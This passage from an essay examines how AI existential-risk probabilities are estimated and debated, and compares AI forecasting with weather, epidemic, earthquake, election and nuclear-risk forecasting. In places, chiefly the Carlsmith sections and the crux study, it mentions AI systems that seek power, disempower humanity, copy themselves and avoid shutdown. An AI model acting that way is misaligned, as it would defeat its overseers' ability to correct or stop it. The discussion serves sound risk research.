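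In May 2022 Joseph Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the six steps. Expecting faster AI progress can't fully explain the increase. Even if he had become certain of the first step, the product of the six probabilities would have risen only to 7.9%, so he must also have become more worried about a later step or about routes to catastrophe that the six steps don't cover.

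### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky, the critic of biological anchors, has warned that splitting an event into many stages can produce almost any low number. One reason is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that safe AI is hard to build and a 10% chance that humanity loses control, and thinks control can be lost only if safe AI is hard to build. Multiplying these gives 4%, but the right answer is 10%, because the second factor should have been the chance of losing control if safe AI is hard to build, which is 25%.

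Reluctance to give very high probabilities has a similar effect. A comment under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that anyone could add irrelevant conditions, such as the universe not collapsing first. If a forecaster is too modest to go above 99% on any condition, ten such conditions lower the final probability by about a tenth.

Carlsmith checked for these problems by rewriting the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. He also restated it in terms of avoiding the catastrophe and got a consistent answer. He doubts that these checks remove much bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also notes that a short argument can hide conditions that must all be met, and that some events do require many steps.

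Eli Lifland, later a co-author of the AI 2027 timelines, raises a different objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that the report lists the steps by which humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when it should list the steps needed to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. If there were six such steps, each with an 80% chance of success given the ones before, the chance of completing all six would be only 26%, and multiplication would make safety, rather than catastrophe, look unlikely.

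Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who made a similar objection, gave 85%, 95% and 95% for three steps close to Carlsmith's short version. The product is 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's figure. They differ only modestly on whether the technology will exist by 2070. Most of the gap comes from the final step, to which Carlsmith gives 20% and Soares 95%. Breaking the estimate into steps helps locate the disagreement but provides no evidence to resolve it.

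Carlsmith also had doubts that favored a lower probability. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways their authors never considered. And he discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about it.

### How 18.7% became 1.6%

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates argued that estimates like Carlsmith's are too high because they ignore how uncertain each step is. He wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for changing its views on AI. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument that assumed AGI would be invented and set no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

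The estimate from the 14 respondents who called themselves experts was higher, at 29.6%. More than half of the difference was due to one step, whether power-seeking AI systems would go on to disempower humanity. The experts put the probability of this at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group.

Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the combinations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. One low answer makes the whole product small, however high the others are, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The geometric mean of the 5,000 results was 1.6%.

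The choice of mean greatly affects the result. Suppose three people put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 20.3%. For the kind of geometric mean Bates used, we first convert the answers to odds, which are 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Their product is 1 to 891, and its cube root is 1 to 9.6, or a probability of 9.4%. The second row below shows how the means change if the most optimistic person gives an even lower probability.

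| Three answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 2.2% |

One person's answer has fallen by less than a percentage point, but the geometric mean has fallen by three quarters.

The arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated results is about 9.7%. Random sampling could not have lowered this mean, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the draws are independent. The starting figure of 18.7% was higher because Bates had also used geometric means to average the answers to each question, and this kind of mean is pulled toward 100% when most answers are high. Using geometric means therefore raised his starting figure and lowered his final one.

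Readers objected that 1.6% is the wrong number to act on. If 100 machines each have a 1% chance of failing and another 100 each have a 49% chance, about 50 of the 200 will fail. The chance that a randomly chosen machine fails is therefore 25%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and anyone who bet using that figure would lose money.

Geometric means are a respectable way to pool several people's forecasts of the same event, and Bates defended his choice on that ground, though not very strongly. That is a reason to use a geometric mean for the survey answers, before combining the steps. But once the simulation has produced a set of possible risk levels, the probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean.

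Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. It works well there because the average number of civilisations can be a misleading guide to whether there are any. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. Bates averages probabilities of the event he is asking about, so this problem doesn't arise.

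His broader claim, that we probably live in a low-risk world, has a different weakness, which is that the survey doesn't record why people chose their probabilities. Someone may say 50% because they think the outcome is a coin toss, or because they think the problem is either very easy or almost hopeless and can't tell which. Only the second reason implies a belief in low-risk and high-risk worlds. Bates also acknowledges that his method fails if the steps are correlated. The random draws can combine one person's optimism about building safe AI with another's pessimism about containing it, even if nobody holds both views.

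He is right that an average can hide a wide spread. A government might prepare differently for a risk known to be 10% than for one that is either 1% or 40%, if it could find out which. But for a bet made today, his simulations support a figure near 10%, which only summarizes what 42 people believed.

### What does 5% mean for something that can happen only once?

A probability can describe a frequency, such as how many drivers out of a thousand have an accident in a year. Carlsmith's 5% can't be a frequency, since there is no series of human civilisations that have built advanced AI. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s developed another account, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief, reflected in the bets they would accept.

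Such beliefs must be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and no catastrophe a 90% chance. By their own figures, $5 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe occurs, and $90 is a fair price for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. A buyer can get both tickets for $95 and is certain to collect $100.

Carlsmith avoids this trap by assigning 5% to catastrophe and 95% to its absence, and Soares does so by assigning 77% and 23%. We therefore can't use coherence to decide which of them to believe. Carlsmith's six-step and three-step versions agree, which shows that his beliefs are consistent with each other, but we need evidence about AI to judge whether they are accurate.

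In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where there is no basis for a number. Someone who still has to make a decision under uncertainty can use an imprecise probability, which is a range. If the range is 1% to 40%, a safeguard that is justified at any risk above 0.5% is clearly worth adopting. A safeguard that is justified only above 10% remains in dispute, and quoting a single figure would hide that.

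### Should governments use these numbers?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the existing estimates lack support. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, should be able to explain why. They consider three ways a forecaster could supply that explanation and reject all of them.

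A forecaster could estimate the probability from how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do. This requires choosing a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. The choice always takes some intuition, but insurers' estimates may vary by only a fifth depending on it. For human extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

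Theory can sometimes substitute for a record of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from physics how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much energy it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Models based on the brain's computation forecast when AGI will arrive, but they rest on much less secure assumptions and don't address loss of control.

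That leaves estimates based on the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament. The middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to be visible on the chart.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't show that a forecaster is skilled at predicting very unlikely events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a trillion questions to tell reliably from their Brier scores that the first is better. They conclude that exaggerating small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

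That conclusion is too strong, because the figure of a trillion comes mostly from giving the forecasters different questions. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ only where their forecasts do, and much of the luck cancels out. A rough calculation then gives about 80,000 questions, or about 800 if every event has a true probability below 1%. That is a lot of work but possible. The harder problem, which they also raise, is that forecasts of 800 unlikely events in politics or sport might reveal very little about someone's judgement of AI.

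Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and because the forecasting community overlaps with communities that worry about existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules encourage a forecaster with a wide range of estimates to report the mean, which is often higher than the median. Reporting the mean isn't a bias if the number is for making decisions, for the same reason that the arithmetic mean was right for the 200 machines.

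### If the numbers are unreliable, so is confidence in safety

A reader replied under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the existential risk from AI, nobody can be confident that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast about that risk when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase it.

They answer part of this in a footnote. They don't examine reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it only determines who has to justify a policy and is not evidence that the risk is low. They would rather governments chose policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader accepted this and added that the policies should also work well if the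 risk is high.

Molly Hickman, who worked on forecasting at Metaculus, defended the use of explicit probabilities. Words such as "negligible" are so vague that two officials can agree on one while expecting very different things. Numbers also let us see who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress and compare how people's views change. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which, like an AI catastrophe, had no clear reference class. While commentators contradicted each other, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion.

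The example shows that judgement can be informative about an unusual event. But that forecast could be scored within weeks, whereas a forecast for 2100 can't be scored in time to help. Hickman's case for accountability is therefore stronger for nearer AI milestones than for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting such milestones, as long as the outcomes are well defined.

In another of her examples, a person puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-assisted cyber attack, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the person's overall figure. This is probably a slip, since she calls the increase tenfold when it is a thousandfold. Nobody could have caught it if she had written "very unlikely"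 and "somewhat more worrying", so the example supports her case in a way she may not have intended.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem with basing policy on a single probability. Choosing a policy requires estimating how much it would change the risk. For an asteroid, we can estimate the risk if nobody acts, and then how much deflecting it would reduce that risk. For AI, that baseline is unclear, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Carlsmith already assumes in his estimates that people will respond to warnings and try to correct failures, so citing his 5% as a reason to skip those precautions would be a mistake.

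### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

If neither past cases nor theory can settle the question, perhaps people who disagree can find future evidence that would. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for such evidence (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The worried group were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

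The project's participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith did, as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which machines permanently control a large and prosperous humanity, so the results aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

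Participants read background material and debated in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

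The main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration of such abilities. The worried group would be reassured if several more years of progress passed without one.

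For a typical pair of participants, one from each group, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A dramatic answer could move someone's forecast much further, but coherence limits how far people can expect to move on average. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried participant who starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an encouraging development. The participant would lower their forecast to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average 25%, as coherence requires.

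The most informative questions for the worried participants were mostly about research on making AI safe, while for the sceptics they were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI progress mattered little to either group. One of the more informative questions for both was whether their own peers would change their minds, perhaps because they expected trusted colleagues to do so only in response to strong new evidence.

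The two groups had similar expectations about AI's abilities, so these don't explain the disagreement either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, and the worried group's median was 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups came close to agreeing about risk over the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of disasters that included halving the population or making most lives miserable.

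Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. Each group was in effect using its own reference class, and no one can tell which is right from questions that resolve by 2030.

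Most of the questions resolve only in 2030, so it is too early to say which group forecast the near future better. A finding by METR or a similar group could resolve the question about dangerous abilities as "yes" at any time before then, but the question can resolve as "no" only at the deadline. Even if one group proves clearly more accurate by 2030, its forecasts for 2100 might not deserve more trust, because accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to beliefs about extinction in the 2022 tournament.

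## Comparison with weather, earthquake, epidemic and election forecasting

Waiting can't settle the dispute over existential risk, because the event can happen only once. Forecasters in older fields face milder versions of this problem. They have found ways to test many of their forecasts, but their experience also shows where testing stops working. How well they can test a forecast depends heavily on how many outcomes they can observe.

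### Weather and epidemics

Weather forecasts are the easiest of the four to test, because national weather services issue them every day for thousands of places and anyone can check them within days. The usual baselines are persistence (tomorrow will be like today) and climatology (the long-run average for the place and date). Constant feedback exposes a biased model quickly, and the useful range of forecasts has grown by about one day per decade over recent decades.

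In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up a similar system for epidemic forecasts, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, teams used a standard format to submit forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. By May 2022 the Hub had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

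*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 79 weeks of death forecasts from 28 models. Eighteen models beat a baseline that repeated the latest week's number, with a margin of error taken from past weekly changes. The most accurate was the ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts and had 39% less error than the baseline. Some teams were badly overconfident. The 95% intervals from three models contained the actual number only about a third of the time.

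Forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The baseline's error almost doubled over the same range, because last week's deaths are a much poorer guide to next month than to next week. The lowest error of any model was 30% below the baseline's at one week and 43% below it at four, so skill measured against this baseline rose with distance even though accuracy fell. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state. Their errors were about three to four times as large as at one week, mostly because they underestimated the chance that deaths would rise again.

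The models also tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring models only at such turning points, when forecasts matter most, could reward those that regularly predict dramatic change. The same caution applies to a forecaster who becomes famous for predicting one jump in AI ability.

### Earthquake models fixed in advance

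Seismologists have fewer events to work with, so they set the rules of the test more carefully. In 2001 a working group on Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) invited rival teams to forecast earthquakes in California. Each team stated how many earthquakes it expected in every combination of place, period and magnitude (*Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting*, 2013). The first experiment covered 2006 to 2011, and teams could use only data from before 2006.

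RELM grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an independent body that supplies the data, keeps the submitted models and publishes the standards for judging them. It tests each model only on earthquakes recorded after the team submitted it. The Italian test region has 8,993 grid cells, according to *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024).

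The original CSEP method gives each cell a log-likelihood. If a model expects λ earthquakes and *n* occur, it scores

−λ + *n* ln λ − ln *n*!

Suppose one model forecasts 0.1 earthquakes in a cell and another forecasts 0.02. If an earthquake occurs, the first model scores 1.53 higher than the second. If none occurs, it scores 0.08 lower. A model that predicts earthquakes everywhere loses points in the quiet cells. In this example, the gain from one cell with an earthquake offsets the losses from about 19 cells without one.

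*Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) separates prospective tests from two weaker kinds. A retrospective test uses past earthquakes that the modellers may already know about. A pseudo-prospective test hides the later data from the model, but not from the person who built it. Most of the curves fitted to METR's chart have passed only retrospective tests.

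Even with careful rules, testing earthquake forecasts can take years because earthquakes are infrequent. When CSEP launched its Italian experiment in August 2009, teams submitted eighteen forecasts for the next five and ten years. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) compares twelve of them with past records in the meantime, and describes a trade-off between how robust the results are and how long an experiment lasts.

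### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose one forecaster gives a certain kind of event a 5% chance each time and another gives it 10%, and that 5% is correct. Each time the event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or 1.056. Each time it does happen, the evidence favours the second by a factor of 2. The average gain for the first forecaster, in logarithms, is

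0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.0167

Strong evidence might mean a likelihood ratio of 20, so that the outcomes are 20 times as probable under one forecast as under the other. The gains then have to add up to ln 20, or 3.00, which takes about 180 independent events on average. Chance can easily raise the number needed. About nine of the 180 events should happen, but if twelve do, the ratio is only about 2.

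| True rate | Rival forecast | Independent events needed | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 23 | 6 |
| 5% | 10% | 180 | 9 |
| 1% | 2% | 960 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,700 | 10 |

When an event's true rate is low, forecasters need to see it happen about ten times to tell that rate from double the rate. A weather station that gets a 5% forecast of rain on one day in ten could tell 5% from 10% in about five years, if those days are independent. Larger disagreements need fewer events (telling 5% from 50% takes about six), but even six is too many for an existential catastrophe, which can happen only once.

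### Presidential elections

*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time with a pundit who flips a coin. It finds that the forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the pundit. The table above gives almost the same answer for error rates of 25% and 50%. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections.

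State results seem to offer more data, but a polling error in one state usually appears in others too. If each state forecast has error variance σ² and any two in the same year have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy after *T* elections in *N* states is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*

Adding states shrinks only the first term. With 51 results (the states and Washington, DC) and a correlation of 0.2, one election provides as much information as 4.6 independent results. In simulations based on a real election model, it took 68 to 88 years of state results to distinguish a perfect forecaster from three current rivals. These simulations assumed that elections never change, so the true wait is probably longer.

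A voter choosing which forecast to read can use weaker evidence than a likelihood ratio of 20. In the 75% example, reaching a ratio of 3 would take about eight elections, which is within a lifetime. But the correlation problem also applies to AI. With the same correlation of 0.2, a tournament with ten questions a year about 5% events would provide the equivalent of about 3.6 independent questions a year. It would need 50 years to tell 5% from 10%, instead of the 18 it would need if the questions were independent.

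### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the risk of accidents too rare to count. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and the safety systems that would have to fail for the core to melt. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, an emergency pump fails one time in 100, and a backup pump also fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the core melts once in 10 million years. If the backup always fails when the first pump does, perhaps because the same flood disables both, the core melts once in 100,000 years.

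This resembles Carlsmith's multiplication of steps, except that pumps fail often enough for engineers to measure the rate. But the whole calculation is still hard to check. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

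The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one core melt. There have been five major ones: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. If the estimate were right, the probability of five or more would be 0.4%. But one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, and if they count as one accident, the probability of three or more is 8%. The study examined only two American plants, so this is a loose test. Even with decades of data, the result depends on whether melts with a shared cause count as separate events.

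### Forecasts over 25 years

Few long-range forecasts have a usable record. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. Whether and when this came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands of people or billions.

The best evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts for the next 5, 10 and 25 years made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated which countries' borders would change.

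| Topic | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts on nuclear weapons beat both the non-experts and a demanding baseline that used the actual rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, both groups beat the baseline, but the experts did not clearly do better than the non-experts. Forecasting 25 years ahead is therefore possible for at least some questions.

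The result rests on very few events, though. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every new nuclear power in the data. The main statistical test used 126 combinations of country and period, but Pakistan's 1998 tests decided five of them, so the evidence is weaker than 126 independent cases would provide. The probability scale moved in steps of 10 points, and 65% of the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects with known warning signs to give forecasters a fair chance, and describe their own method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". AI progress is fast, and there are no agreed warning signs of a catastrophe.

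The study also covered nuclear war. Experts on nuclear weapons gave it an average chance of 5% within ten years, while the others gave it 13%. No war happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened by 2007, they would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Someone who dismisses the risk of an AI catastrophe will likewise tend to score slightly better every year until one happens. For the next hundred years, the experts' average forecast was 40% and the others' was 42%, so the experts' better record couldn't help anyone choose between the two groups.

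### Forecasts that influence what they predict

Publishing a forecast can affect an election but not an earthquake. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, found in experiments that probabilistic forecasts make people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. If it is the favourite's supporters who stay at home, publishing the forecast makes it less accurate. An epidemic forecast can also become less accurate when its warning leads people to avoid each other.

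Forecasts of AI progress can also make themselves come true, as Moore's law did. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. A forecast of catastrophe can make itself less likely to come true if it leads companies or governments to take precautions. A prediction that AI will automate research in 2027 may both attract investors to the companies involved and persuade a regulator to slow them down. Even a forecast of training loss can affect the result, since engineers who see a run fall behind its predicted curve may look for a bug and fix it.

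Researchers can measure a forecast's influence on an election by showing the forecast to some people and not to others. They can't do this for AI, because there is no separate AI industry unexposed to the forecasts to compare against. Forecasters can partly address the problem by making forecasts conditional, for example on whether governments restrict the largest training runs. Sarma and colleagues recommend this because it also shows officials what their choices would change. However, a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition doesn't come true.

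### The nine AI cases compared

The table lists the nine forecasts or families of forecasts from the preceding sections.

| Forecast | Data | Formal method | Decisive interpretive rule | Test faced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Losses of small models | Power law | Larger runs follow the same curve | Larger runs trained later | Errors often below 1% |
| METR's time horizon | Passes, failures and human times | Logistic curve | Human time measures difficulty for AI | Task families left out of the fit | Good ranking of systems, uncertain hours |
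| Extended time horizons | Horizons by release date | Exponential or S-curve | Shape of the curve and years to include | Systems released later | Low ceiling refuted, long-run exponential too slow |
| Biological anchors | Hardware prices, budgets, brain estimates | Required against affordable compute | Which biological process sets the requirement | Comparison of inputs with later data | Spending about right, algorithmic progress far too slow |
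| AI 2027 timelines | Time horizons and benchmark scores | Simulation | Horizon that amounts to a superhuman coder | Backward run and grades for 2025 | Implausible past, progress slower than in the scenario |
| Surveys and AGI questions | People's stated dates and probabilities | Fitted curves and averages | Wording of the event | Randomised wording and early milestones | Dates differ by decades, milestone errors in both directions |
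| Tournaments | People's probabilities | Medians and scoring rules | Short-run accuracy indicates long-run accuracy | 38 resolved questions | AI progress underestimated, no link to views on extinction |
| AI-assisted attacks | Test scores, a trial and expert estimates | Multiplication of steps | Test results carry over to real attackers | Laboratory trial with novices | Success with AI overestimated, attack risk untested |
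| Existential catastrophe | No past cases | Multiplication of judged probabilities | Choice of steps and reference class | Checks for consistency only | No outcome to score |

All nine forecasts depend on a rule that doesn't come from the data. They also share much of their evidence. The extended trends and the AI 2027 model both use METR's time horizons, and the expert panel forecasts those horizons too, so a flaw in METR's tasks would affect several forecasts that appear separate. Election forecasters face the same problem of correlated errors.

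The cases differ most in how far the predicted event is from the data. Loss forecasts predict loss from measured losses, as rain forecasts predict weather from measured weather. The time horizon trend also stays in one unit, although METR keeps having to change its tasks. Biological anchors uses computing power to predict when AI will transform society, and the AI 2027 model uses task lengths to predict when a company will no longer need its engineers. No one has separately tested the link between the data and the predicted event in these two forecasts. Models of AI-assisted attacks are most like reactor studies, because researchers can at least run experiments on some of the steps.

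### Is AI forecasting a science without a paradigm?

The RAND review of April 2026 is the broadest assessment of the field. Sarma and colleagues find few independent models of when AGI will arrive and little replication of those that exist. They compare the field to early climate projection, which also had high stakes and little feedback, rather than to weather forecasting or macroeconomics.

The comparison with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub supports the review's findings. From January to October 2021, an average of 41 models a week predicted COVID-19 deaths in the same format. The main models of AGI timelines predict different events, and no independent body collects and scores them against a common baseline. But the finding about replication is now somewhat too harsh, because titotal has checked the AI 2027 code. Forecasts of loss have had even closer scrutiny, though the review mainly criticizes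 AGI models.

The review also suggests that disputes about AI timelines look "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field whose members don't share standards of evidence or agree on which questions to ask. More data might then fail to settle the disputes. The description fits the arguments over whether the brain's computation is relevant to AGI, or whether extinct mammals are a good reference class for humanity. It doesn't fit predictions of training loss, where researchers share a measure and an equation and have recognised each other's corrections. (The review also speaks of a "Kuhnian crisis", which for Kuhn is something else, the breakdown of a paradigm that a field already had.)

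Researchers can agree on how to test forecasts before they agree on a theory. RELM's organisers asked for competing models instead of a consensus because they hoped competition would be more useful. AI forecasters who disagree about whether current methods can lead to AGI could still submit forecasts of next year's benchmark scores to the same test.

The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted it. Its human authors found no pattern of bias in the drafts' errors. Even so, the published version repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken claim about experts' predictions, ten years after Grace corrected it. People repeat that mistake too, so its presence doesn't show that the models introduced it, but it is a reason to check the review's factual claims against the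 original studies.

### Which gaps will close with age?

Some of the gaps in AI forecasting exist because the field is young. It has no common format for forecasts of AGI, no standard baseline and no equivalent of CSEP to keep each model unchanged until the outcomes arrive. Other fields built such things fairly quickly. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub was running within weeks of the first forecasts, and RELM took about five years from its first meetings to its first experiment. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes a European hub that later covered 32 countries with a similar baseline. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel already do part of this for AI, but mostly with people's judgements rather than competing models.

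Other gaps between AI forecasting and these fields come from the subject itself and will remain as AI forecasting matures. Americans have elected presidents since the 18th century, and there are still too few elections to tell good forecasters apart. AGI will arrive at most once under any given definition, and a handful of companies using similar methods produce most of the outcomes that could test forecasts before then. Those methods can also change faster than results accumulate, so if it takes ten years to establish that a forecaster is good at predicting language models, the industry may be building something else by then.

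Secrecy is a separate problem. The AI Futures Project's November forecast relies on redacted evidence from Anthropic that outsiders can't check. Nuclear regulators can estimate how often pumps fail because they require operators to report failures. AI companies still mostly choose which internal measurements to share with outsiders. A law could change this practice much sooner than another decade of forecasting would.
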